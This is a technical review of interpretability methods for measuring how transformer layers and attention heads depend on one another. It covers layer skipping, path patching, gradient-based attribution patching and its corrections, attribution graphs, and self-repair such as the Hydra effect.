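Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a model might use some late layers only rarely, when a problem needs a deep computation. A low maximum means that no token in any of the ten problems showed a large change, so the evidence that late layers have little effect on each other is fairly strong for these problems. The evidence that late layers matter as much as early ones for the output is weaker, because a single token can produce a high maximum, and the high values could come from a few tokens where the model was nearly undecided.

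One of their own experiments shows that a maximum can make a model's computation look deeper than it is. After they fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on arithmetic, the maximum effects of its later layers rose. In individual examples, though, the effect was mostly marginal, with changes only at the last one or two tokens before the prediction.

The relative change can also be large simply because the layer normally adds very little. If a layer normally adds a vector of length 0.1 at some position and a skip changes that vector by 0.2, the score is 2, even though both lengths are negligible compared with the residual stream. Taking the maximum picks out these cases. Csordás and colleagues limited the range of their maps to 0 to 1, which keeps such outliers from dominating the maps but doesn't distinguish them from real dependence.

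Ten problems can rule out common effects but not rare ones. If late layers built on each other in one GSM8K problem in twenty, a random sample of ten would miss all such problems 60% of the time. Even if none of the ten showed the effect, it could occur in up to 26% of problems, at 95% confidence. The many tokens in each problem aren't independent samples, because they belong to the same text and calculation. Reporting the average alongside the maximum would help, as would reporting the share of tokens above some threshold.

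### Whether harder problems use more layers

If late layers were in reserve for difficult problems, their effects should grow with difficulty. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect *e_l* on future tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

For example, a three-layer model with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a depth score of 1.5. If a harder problem changed the effects to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score would rise to 2.3. Csordás and colleagues computed the score for maths problems of different difficulty and for questions that require chaining different numbers of facts, with 20 random examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

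They also erased the residual stream at a single position after a chosen layer, replacing it with an average over many GSM8K texts. If this harms the answer, later layers still use information from that position. In simple arithmetic problems, erasing any token of the calculation harmed the answer up to about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and had little effect after that.

A model that worked through a calculation one step per layer should need the later numbers until later layers, because it would use them in later steps. Csordás and colleagues found no such delay and inferred that the model doesn't compose the steps this way. The Qwen models needed the tokens until a later layer, but that layer also didn't vary with a step's position in the calculation.

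This doesn't seem to be a limit of the architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps did use more layers. They suggest that ordinary language models may use much of their capacity to predict inherently uncertain text, such as the wording of a question. The small models used their layers more fully when they were trained to predict only the answers.

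### Growing a model during training

Kapl and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether training causes the pattern by comparing models with the same architecture and training data but different training schedules. Their larger models had 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. The baseline had all its layers from the start, while the "grown" models began with four layers and repeatedly gained four more in the middle. Each new block started as a copy of existing layers and then changed with further training. The two growth methods, MIDAS and LIDAS, differ in which layers they copy.

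The baseline's late layers contributed little. Kapl and colleagues trained an extra output step for each layer and stopped the computation early. The baseline reached its final accuracy on a variable-lookup task by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, and skipping their later layers affected future tokens more.

The maps of the grown models showed a pattern that repeated every four layers. In the middle blocks, skipping the second layer usually disrupted later computation most and often had its largest effect on the third. The local version showed that the third layer of each block read directly from almost all earlier layers. These direct effects weakened in deeper blocks, which Kapl and colleagues attribute to those blocks drawing on more inputs at once. This is consistent with a layer depending strongly on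 its total input but only slightly on each earlier layer.

They also changed the order of layers without removing any. If late layers work independently, reversing their order should do little damage. The baseline tolerated reversals of four consecutive late layers. MIDAS models were much more sensitive, especially when the reversed group contained the end of one block and the beginning of the next.

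However, grown models tolerated swaps of whole four-layer blocks better than the baseline did. Such a swap preserves the order of layers within each block, and the blocks have similar roles because of how the models were grown. A model can therefore tolerate a swap because two groups of layers are interchangeable, even if the layers within each group depend on each other.

| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy on maths word problems | Accuracy on simple reasoning tasks |
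|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The models that used their late layers more were therefore better at reasoning, although all the models predicted ordinary text about equally well. This comparison shows that weak dependence among late layers results partly from the training method. It doesn't show that stronger dependence between layers improved reasoning, because growing a model also changes other things, including the similarity between blocks.

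Kapl and colleagues also tested a method that scales down the normalised inputs of deeper layers to limit the growth of the stream. The depth score fell below the baseline's. It should have risen if that growth were the main reason late layers are weak, so the result suggests that the growth is at most part of the explanation.

### Protein models

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the skipping method to transformers trained on proteins, where each token is an amino acid, in *From Words to Amino Acids*. They tested 26 models from seven families on 40 protein sequences. By the same calculation as before, if none of the 40 showed a strong effect, it could still occur in about 7% of proteins, compared with 26% of maths problems when only ten are tested.

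Many of these models read a sequence in both directions and learn to fill in missing tokens, so they have no "future" tokens. Siji and colleagues replaced the future-tokens version with a new procedure:

1. Hide 15% of the tokens in a sequence.
2. Choose between 20% and 80% of the hidden positions, and a similar share of the visible ones.
3. Skip a layer at the chosen positions only.
4. Measure the effect at the hidden positions that were not chosen.

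This preserves the purpose of the original version, because the effect can still reach the measured positions only through attention. However, Siji and colleagues describe comparing whole representations in later layers, while Csordás and colleagues compare what each layer adds, so the two studies' effect sizes may not be comparable.

The late layers had weak effects in nearly every family. In the widely used ESM2 family, the difference between early and late layers was clear in models with at least 150 million parameters and grew with model size. In the largest ESM2 model, with 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on later ones. The representations in these late layers were also very similar to each other, as expected if each layer made only small changes.

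The models that read in both directions also had a region of weak effects among their early layers. This was most pronounced in ESM3, which processes protein structure as well as sequence. Its earliest layers had weaker effects than its middle and later layers. Its representations of a protein's sequence and structure were very similar through the first 60% of its layers, then diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers align the two kinds of information and that the main computation happens later.

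ProGen3's late layers showed the usual weakness, but it didn't increase in larger versions of the model. ProGen3 sends each token through only some of its parameters, and Siji and colleagues suggest this may help it use its depth. The seven families differ in training data as well as design, so comparing them can't show whether this routing is the cause.

### Reading a problem and writing the solution

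In the experiments on ordinary language models, the boundary between past and future tokens was a random position in the text. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, instead placed it where the model stops reading a problem and starts writing a solution. They skipped a layer only while the model read the prompt, then restored it and measured the effect on the text the model wrote. This tests whether later computation relies on what the layer extracted from the question.

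They also skipped layers throughout, and they used the local version either at all positions or only for the tokens the model generated. To choose components, they recorded the size of every attention head's output at each step of a solution. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much information the two outputs carried only together and how much each carried alone. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the heads with relatively more joint information were mostly in the middle layers.

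Zhang and colleagues found that removing middle-layer components chosen this way changed later computation more and reduced accuracy more than removing components from other regions or at random. In Google's Gemma3-12B-IT, removing heads with high joint information did the most damage, and removing heads at the low end of the scale did the least.

The head removals measure the heads' importance but don't show which components relied on them. The selection method doesn't show this either, since it detects only statistical relationships between the sizes of the heads' outputs.

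Zhang and colleagues' account agrees with the Llama results that the last layers have weak effects. It differs on the first layers, which strongly affected later computation in Llama but belong to the less influential outer region in Zhang and colleagues' account. The choice of model may explain part of this difference, since the early layers of Qwen 3 32B also built little on each other. Across these studies, weak effects from late layers are a much more consistent finding than any particular role for early ones.

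### From layers to single heads

A layer's score can be low even when one of its heads depends completely on the cut input. Suppose a layer has 64 heads whose outputs have equal length and are at right angles to each other. If the cut removes one head's whole output, the layer's attention output changes by 1/√64, or 12.5%, which would look like weak dependence on a map of layers. The score also doesn't show whether the missing information affected where a head attends or what it copies.

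*Interpretability in the Wild* traced these relationships for individual heads in GPT-2 small with path patching. The researchers started from the prediction and worked backwards. In the example sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", they found three links:

- **Queries:** Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy it. Their queries depend on the S-inhibition heads, which steer them away from "John".
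- **Values:** The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Through their values, they pick up information from heads that have detected the repetition.
- **Keys:** Some of the heads that detect the repetition are the induction heads whose keys, as noted earlier, depend on previous-token heads.

A name-mover head cut off from the S-inhibition heads could still attend to a name and copy it, because the copying operation is in its own weights. But it would lose an important signal for choosing the right name, since it depends on other heads for much of the information about which name to avoid.

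Interactions between repetition-detecting heads and S-inhibition heads range widely in strength, which suggests that such links vary greatly between heads with the same role. Saying that one group of heads depends on another can therefore hide large differences between individual links.

Adhikari cut the three routes separately in a much simpler model, the two-layer transformer with one head per layer mentioned at the start. It has only six names to choose from and an eight-dimensional stream. There are just 60 possible sequences, so an experimenter can test all of them rather than a sample that might miss rare inputs.

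Training produced dependence between this model's heads, even though the model could have solved the task without it, as the one-layer model does. The first head's attention at the third name changes with the order of the names, and Adhikari infers that this head gathers information there for the second head to use.

Adhikari says the model combines information mainly through queries and keys, but in the results given earlier, cutting the values route reduced accuracy far more than cutting the keys route. The size of these drops depends partly on what replaces the cut input, so repeating the cuts with mean or resampled replacements would help show whether the values route matters more.

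Adhikari's model has three routes between heads to test, compared with 28,512 in GPT-2 small. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, which makes almost 39 million routes, so testing each one in a separate run is impractical.

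## Estimating dependence from gradients

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLP blocks, embedding and final prediction, counting edges into each head's queries, keys and values separately. Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two forward passes per edge for each text, or about 6.5 million passes for 100 texts, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025). Gradients can estimate all of these effects from a few passes per text, but some of the estimates are badly wrong.

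### Attribution patching

Let *M*(*a*) be a number computed from the model's output, such as the loss or a logit difference, viewed as a function of one activation *a*. Patching replaces *a* with its value *a′* on another text, a change of *δ* = *a′* − *a*. If the change is small, *M* is close to a straight line over that distance, so

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient ∇*M* lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the activation. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) on the clean text and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Patching in the corrupted activation changes the entries by −2 and 1, so its estimated effect is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) = −2.

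Nanda introduced this estimate for language models in *Attribution Patching*. One backward pass computes the gradient for every activation at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token text, Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to edges. A receiver *r* reads a sum of earlier outputs, so altering the edge from a sender *c* changes the receiver's input *x_r* by exactly the change in the sender's output *o_c*. The score of the edge is therefore

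$$\text{score}(c \to r) = (o_c' - o_c) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_r}$$

All senders to the same receiver share one gradient, so scoring another sender takes only one more multiplication. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 texts took 1.6 seconds on one graphics card.

### Using a sub-network's own output as the target

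If *M* is the model's loss, an edge's score estimates how much the edge matters to the final prediction. The sum of the scores of all edges entering a sub-network *S* from outside estimates the numerator of the loss score, which is the rise in loss from cutting *S*'s external input.

The output score needs a different target because it measures how much *S*'s own output changes. The squared distance between the altered and normal outputs doesn't work as a target, because it is at its minimum, zero, in the normal run. Its gradient there is therefore also zero, and every edge gets a score of zero.

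A better target is the length of *S*'s output along its normal direction. In the earlier example, *S* normally writes (3, 4) and writes (3, 1) after the cut. The normal direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the target falls by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Dividing by the normal length of 5 gives 0.48, compared with an output score of 0.6. The estimate is lower because it ignores changes at right angles to the normal output. To estimate the full change, an experimenter can run one backward pass per output dimension, or 64 passes for a typical head.

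When a sub-network spans several layers, the gradient should flow only through members of *S*. If it also flowed through outside components, the estimate would include those components' responses, which the full cut prevents.

Gradients may not be necessary when *S* is a single head. The head's direct dependence on a sender involves only the head's own computation, so an experimenter can recompute that head with the altered input without running the rest of the model. Gradients save much more computation when the target is the final prediction or *S* is large.

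The gradient estimate for several inputs together is always the sum of their separate estimates, even when the true effects don't combine this way. Gradient estimates are therefore easy to combine but can't detect interactions between inputs.

### Saturation

A linear approximation is unreliable when the receiver has stopped responding to its input. Suppose a receiver outputs min(*e*, 1), where *e* is its external input. If *e* is 3 on the clean text and 0 on the corrupted text, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0.

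| Method | Slope used | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | – | −1 |
| Gradient at the clean input | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted input | 1 | −3 |
| Average of the two gradients | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | −1 |

At *e* = 3 the receiver is above its ceiling, so a small change has no effect and the gradient suggests complete independence. At *e* = 0 the slope is 1, and extending that line over a distance of 3 overshoots. Integrated gradients average the slope along the whole path between the two inputs:

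$$\text{IG} = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\, dt$$

The slope is 1 on a third of the path and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is exact. In practice, the experimenter samples a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points (0.15, 0.45 and so on), three lie below the ceiling, so the estimate is −0.9.

Integrating separately for each edge would take most of the original compute, so the usual method for edges, EAP-IG, moves everything from clean to corrupted at once. One version interpolates the input embeddings and another interpolates the activations.

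Moving all the inputs at once changes what the score measures. Suppose a receiver multiplies two external inputs, *a* and *b*, which are both 1 on the clean text and 0 on the corrupted one. Cutting either input alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of −1. If both move together, the gradient for *a* equals the current value of *b*, which averages 0.5 along the path, so each input gets a score of −0.5. These scores are wrong for single cuts, but they add up to −1, the correct effect of cutting both.

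For bridge dependence, this property is useful when only *S*'s external input changes along the path, because the scores then divide the effect of the joint cut among the senders. The total effect can be measured exactly without integration, by replacing all the external input in a single run.

### Softmax, normalisation and cancellation

Attention heads saturate too, because the softmax function that turns match scores into attention weights hardly responds to small changes when one score is far above the others. Suppose a head can attend to two positions and the first has a score 10 higher, giving it a weight of 0.99995. If patching a key makes that score 10 lower than the other, the weight falls almost to 0, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0009. An induction head that attends firmly to the right token could therefore seem not to rely on the previous-token head.

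In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified this as a common cause of missed components. Their fix recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for what happens after that. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fix also works for edges into queries and keys, since altering such an edge changes a query or key.

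Normalisation causes a similar error when one signal dominates the stream. Suppose *S* reads (7, 1), where 7 is external. The root mean square is 5, so *S* receives the external signal as 7/5 = 1.4. Removing that signal lowers this to 0. But a small change to the 7 also changes the divisor, which cancels nearly all of the effect, so the slope is only 0.004. Multiplying the slope by −7 gives a predicted fall of 0.028, a fiftieth of the true change. Treating the divisor as fixed gives a slope of 1/5 and the correct answer here, but would miss any real effect of rescaling on other signals.

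Both examples involve large changes. Nanda found the approximation decent for "small" activations such as head outputs but bad for "big" ones such as a whole residual stream. Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where the median error was 5.1% for attention heads and 42.1% for the residual stream. Cutting all external input at once is closer to the residual stream case, so gradients are least reliable for the intervention that defines a dependence score.

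Gradient estimates can also be far off when a component affects the output through several routes with opposite signs. Suppose its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, 90% too low. This error can affect the loss score, but not a direct edge into a single head when the target is that head's own output, because there is only one route.

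Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If only one of two opposing routes passes through the blocked layer, the other route's effect is no longer cancelled. GradDrop takes 12 extra backward passes in GPT-2 small and 80 in Llama 3.1 70B.

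They also take absolute values before averaging over texts, so that opposite effects on different texts don't cancel. But this also prevents random errors from cancelling. If 300 edges into *S* have no real effect, but each has an average absolute error of 0.01, their absolute scores add up to 3, and *S* looks more dependent on them than on one edge with a real effect of 2. Summing absolute scores across senders also hides real cancellation between inputs. It is safer to report signed and absolute totals together, and to use absolute scores mainly for choosing which edges to test.

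AtP\* combines the attention repair with GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it as a filter, then running exact patching on the components with the highest estimates. Zhang and Wang later wrote their own version and tested it on Pythia-410M. Their version lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for MLP neurons.

### Correcting for curvature

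Zhang and Wang trace most of the remaining error to curvature. A more accurate approximation adds a second term:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of *M*, which describe how the gradient changes. If *M*(*a*) = *a*² and *a* goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient term is 2 × 2 = 4, and the second term adds another 4. Computing the second term takes one additional backward pass, because it needs only the product *Hδ*, not the full matrix.

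*H* covers everything between the patched component and the output. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between *H* and the curvature of the component's own activation function, which is much easier to calculate. Using this local curvature to correct the estimates for neurons produced errors above 750%, far worse than with no correction.

A single correction can overshoot when the change is large, so they also split the change into five steps and correct each one. They tested attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: IOI, recalling facts, and "Greater-Than". In Greater-Than, the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

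| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
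| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |

The correction works very well on IOI in most models, but on factual recall its error stayed above 30% in every model tested, even with five steps. The integrated gradients in this table move one head at a time, so with enough steps they should match exact patching. Their large errors are therefore puzzling. On IOI in Pythia-410M, their error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Some of the reported error in the hardest cases may come from something other than the approximation, such as a mismatch between how the estimates and the exact effects were computed.

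An estimation error can leave an important head out of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765 on IOI, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the second term divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad, so the warning is better for choosing what to check than for rejecting results. It can also miss complete saturation. In the min(*e*, 1) example, the first and second derivatives are both zero at *e* = 3, so the estimate and its correction are zero too.

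The corrections require two backward passes for one step and ten for five steps, compared with one for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrating separately for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on their larger models.

The batched correction takes little compute because it uses a single product *Hδ*, computed with all components changing together. Each component's correction therefore includes its interactions with the others. For the receiver that multiplies *a* and *b*, the plain gradient gives the correct −1 for each input alone. The batched correction changes both scores to −0.5, the same as moving everything at once. These scores are more accurate for cutting both inputs together but less accurate for cutting only one.

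To test edge scores, Zhang and Wang kept the highest-scoring edges and measured how far the resulting circuit departed from the full model, so lower is better. For these tests they calculated each edge's correction in isolation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the departure was 0.0352 with edge attribution patching, 0.0321 with EAP-IG and 0.0253 with the five-step correction. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same methods gave 0.0857, 0.0703 and 0.0270. The five-step correction beat both alternatives in five of six settings and was slightly worse than both in the sixth, IOI in Gemma-2-2B. The correction therefore seems to help in choosing circuits, but these results don't show how accurate any single edge's score is, because Zhang and Wang didn't compare each score with an exact effect.

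### Correcting with a few exact measurements

If the errors in gradient estimates follow a pattern, a few exact measurements can reveal it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components on the same text tend to have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It then uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

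For example, if the exact effects of three sampled neurons exceed their estimates by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, the method adds the median, 0.05, to the estimates for the other neurons. The mean would be 0.13 because of one unusual neuron.

They tested this on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using IOI, factual recall and subject–verb agreement. In Gemma-2-9B, the method measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. The comparison method used the same running time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly, and left the other estimates uncorrected.

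| Gemma-2-9B task | Reduction in error | Remaining error, relative to the true effects | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.4% | 0.94% | 2.08 |
| Factual recall | 26.2% | 1.20% | 1.30 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 19.9% | 0.71% | 1.25 |

The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. Whether this saves time depends on the accuracy required. On Gemma's IOI task, exact measurement alone took 16.37 seconds per layer to reach 1% error, nearly eight times as long. For subject–verb agreement, it reached 1% error in 0.43 seconds, so the correction was unnecessary.

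Errors in a component's estimates can also recur from text to text. Averaging over more texts doesn't remove these errors, but an experimenter can measure the component's typical error on some texts and subtract it on others. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this correction reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to selection bias, because they had measured mainly components with large estimates.

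These tests cover heads and neurons but not edges. The method should work for edges if the errors of edges into the same receiver also share a sign. This is plausible because those edges all use the same gradient, but their changes can point in different directions, so it needs testing.

### How much edge scores vary

Méloux and colleagues examined how edge scores vary from text to text. In GPT-2 small, they measured every edge's effect exactly on IOI and Greater-Than, and the standard deviation across texts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

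The variation in the exact effects is real, since an edge can matter more on some texts than on others, and a dependence score should reflect it. The additional variation comes from the gradient estimate. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, averaging over 100 independent texts estimates the mean to within about 10%. Using more texts would therefore reduce this noise, but not the recurring errors in the previous experiments.

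Small uncertainties can change which edges end up in a circuit, because researchers keep some edges and discard the rest. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. The index averaged 0.561 when they resampled texts from the same dataset, 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

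Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, seven ways of computing and combining the scores produced seven Greater-Than circuits, whose overlap with the most typical one was as low as 0.086. Yet six of the seven had error rates of 19% or 20%, so very different sets of edges can perform about equally well.

The IOI results in that model are harder to interpret. The circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they may have been unstable partly because they were poor circuits. A few borderline edges also change the index a lot in circuits this small. Méloux and colleagues didn't test a repair, and they measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small, so it is unclear how much of the instability in the Llama models comes from gradients.

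Some of the variation comes from the choice of corrupted text. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids corrupted texts by looking for gradient directions that many paraphrases of a prompt share. But its method ranks whole heads and parts of MLP blocks by their estimated importance, so it can't show which component relies on which.

### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Holding nonlinear steps fixed also avoids the errors they cause. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced attribution graphs. They replaced a model's MLP blocks with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons, and added error terms so that the replacement reproduces the original output on the text under study. They then froze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that text. The input to each feature is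 then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph.

The graph is exact for the frozen model, but freezing attention removes all dependence that works through queries and keys. Suppose a head attends to two positions, with weight 0.9 on a value of 2 and weight 0.1 on a value of 0, so its output is 1.8. The information in the keys comes from an earlier head, and the values come from the embeddings. Cutting the earlier head makes both weights 0.5 and lowers the output to 1. With the weights frozen at 0.9 and 0.1, the output stays at 1.8, so the cut appears to have no effect.

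Induction heads are a real example of this, because they depend on earlier heads mainly through their queries and keys. A graph with frozen attention would show what induction heads copied but omit most of their dependence on earlier heads. A low dependence score from such a graph therefore doesn't rule out that a head relies on other heads to determine where it attends.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), a follow-up to the same work, addresses why a head attends where it does, which the earlier work left out. A match score is the product of a query and a key. Both are sums over features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The pairs that contribute most to the score help explain where the head attends.

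### Tracing back from a chosen head

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace queries and keys in the same graph as values, without gradients or patching. They treat attention heads and MLP blocks alike as lookups that compute scores, use them to select among stored or incoming values, and add up what they select. After one normal run, the tracing can start from the final prediction or from any component. Starting from a head, it works as follows:

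1. Give the head a credit of 1 and divide it among the positions the head reads, in proportion to what each contributed to its output.
2. Split each position's credit equally between the head's queries, keys and values.
3. Divide each of these shares among the earlier components, in proportion to how much each contributed to the match score (for queries and keys) or to the value.
4. Repeat from the components that received credit until all of it reaches the embeddings.

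For example, if one position supplies three quarters of the head's output, its keys receive a credit of 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. A previous-token head that supplies 80% of the match score through those keys receives a credit of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

The credits can show which components matter within a route, but not whether a head depends more on its queries, keys or values, because each route automatically gets a third of the credit. Chen and colleagues checked the within-route rankings by ranking earlier heads by credit on 100 prompts and comparing the results with the three links that path patching had found in the IOI circuit.

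| Starting point and route | Expected senders | Median rank | Share of traces that found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads, queries | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition heads, values | Heads that detect repeated tokens | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition heads, values | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads, keys | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

In the keys of the name-mover heads, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10 and appeared in 48% of traces. So the method distinguishes between routes into the same head, which an attribution graph with frozen attention can't do.

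Chen and colleagues also compared their connection strengths with ablations in Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed one component's output from the inputs of all later attention blocks, or of all later MLP blocks, and measured the rise in prediction error. The rank correlation within layers was between 0.72 and 0.96. This supports their estimates of the total strength of a component's outgoing connections but doesn't test the estimates for individual connections.

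Credit measures contribution, which can differ from the effect of a cut. Suppose two senders supply 2 and 1 to the receiver that outputs min(*e*, 1). Proportional credit gives them two thirds and one third, but removing either one leaves *e* at 1 or more, so the output doesn't change.

Chen and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-2 small, where components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt involved the IOI task. They repeated the traces on control prompts with no repeated name. In layers 2 to 6 (counting the first layer as 0), components that path patching had linked to the task appeared in these traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the strongest other components appeared at most 19 points less often. In the first layer, neither group changed much. Credit that stays the same on the control prompts probably reflects something the head receives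 on every text, so comparing the two sets of traces helps separate this constant input from information about the repeated name.

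## Redundancy and self-repair

A sub-network can use a piece of information and still show no change when an experimenter removes it, because another source supplies the same information. Suppose one receiver outputs max(*A*, *B*), the larger of two external inputs, and a second outputs min(*A*, *B*), the smaller. Both inputs are 4, and removing an input sets it to zero. Removing either input leaves the first receiver's output at 4 but reduces the second's to 0, because the second needs both.

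| Inputs removed | Output of max(*A*, *B*) | Output of min(*A*, *B*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| *A* | 4 | 0 |
| *B* | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

For the first receiver, each input scores 0% when removed alone, although removing both eliminates the whole output. For the second, each input scores 100%, so the two scores add up to 200%. Keeping the signs of the effects sometimes fixes the total when inputs cancel each other out, but it doesn't fix either total here.

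Restoring inputs gives the opposite pattern. If both inputs are missing, restoring *A* alone brings the first receiver back to 4 and leaves the second at 0. Experimenters can therefore tell the two cases apart by both removing and restoring single inputs, but not by using a gradient estimate. If *A* is 4 and *B* is 3.9, the slope of the maximum with respect to *A* is 1, so the estimate predicts that removing *A* lowers the output by 4, when it actually lowers it by 0.1.

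Cutting all external input at once solves the problem if both copies come from outside the sub-network. If *B* comes from the token embedding instead, the output stays at 4 after the cut and the dependence score is zero. That score is correct for this text, where the sub-network doesn't need other components, but *A* would still affect the output on any text where it was larger than *B*.

### Three mechanisms that hide an effect

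If duplicate information is already present when the experimenter removes one copy, the receiver keeps using the other. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change their outputs in response to the removal and partly compensate for it. Normalisation can also compensate by amplifying the remaining signals.

| Mechanism | Direct effect of a sender on a receiver | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
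| Duplicate information in the receiver's input | Can hide it | Can hide it |
| Components between sender and receiver change their outputs | No influence, because the experimenter holds them fixed | Can hide it |
| Normalisation rescales the remaining signals | Can distort it, unless the experimenter freezes the divisor | Can distort it, unless the experimenter freezes the divisor |

The second row assumes that the experimenter holds every intermediate component fixed, which the original form of path patching doesn't do for MLP blocks.

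The loss score measures the total effect on the prediction, so all three mechanisms can influence it even if the experimenter cuts every bridge at once.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named one form of self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In a 32-layer model, they found that a layer's total effect was often smaller than its direct effect. To find the source of this difference, they removed one layer at a time and recorded how each later layer's direct effect on the preferred next token changed. They replaced the removed layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, because any single replacement gave noisy results.

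In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the preferred token. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP blocks that had been lowering that token's logit now lowered it less.

Compensation is the sum of these later changes. McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line between each removed layer's direct effect and the compensation that followed. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a middle layer with a direct effect of 2 would therefore lower the final logit by only about 0.6. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer after the 13th.

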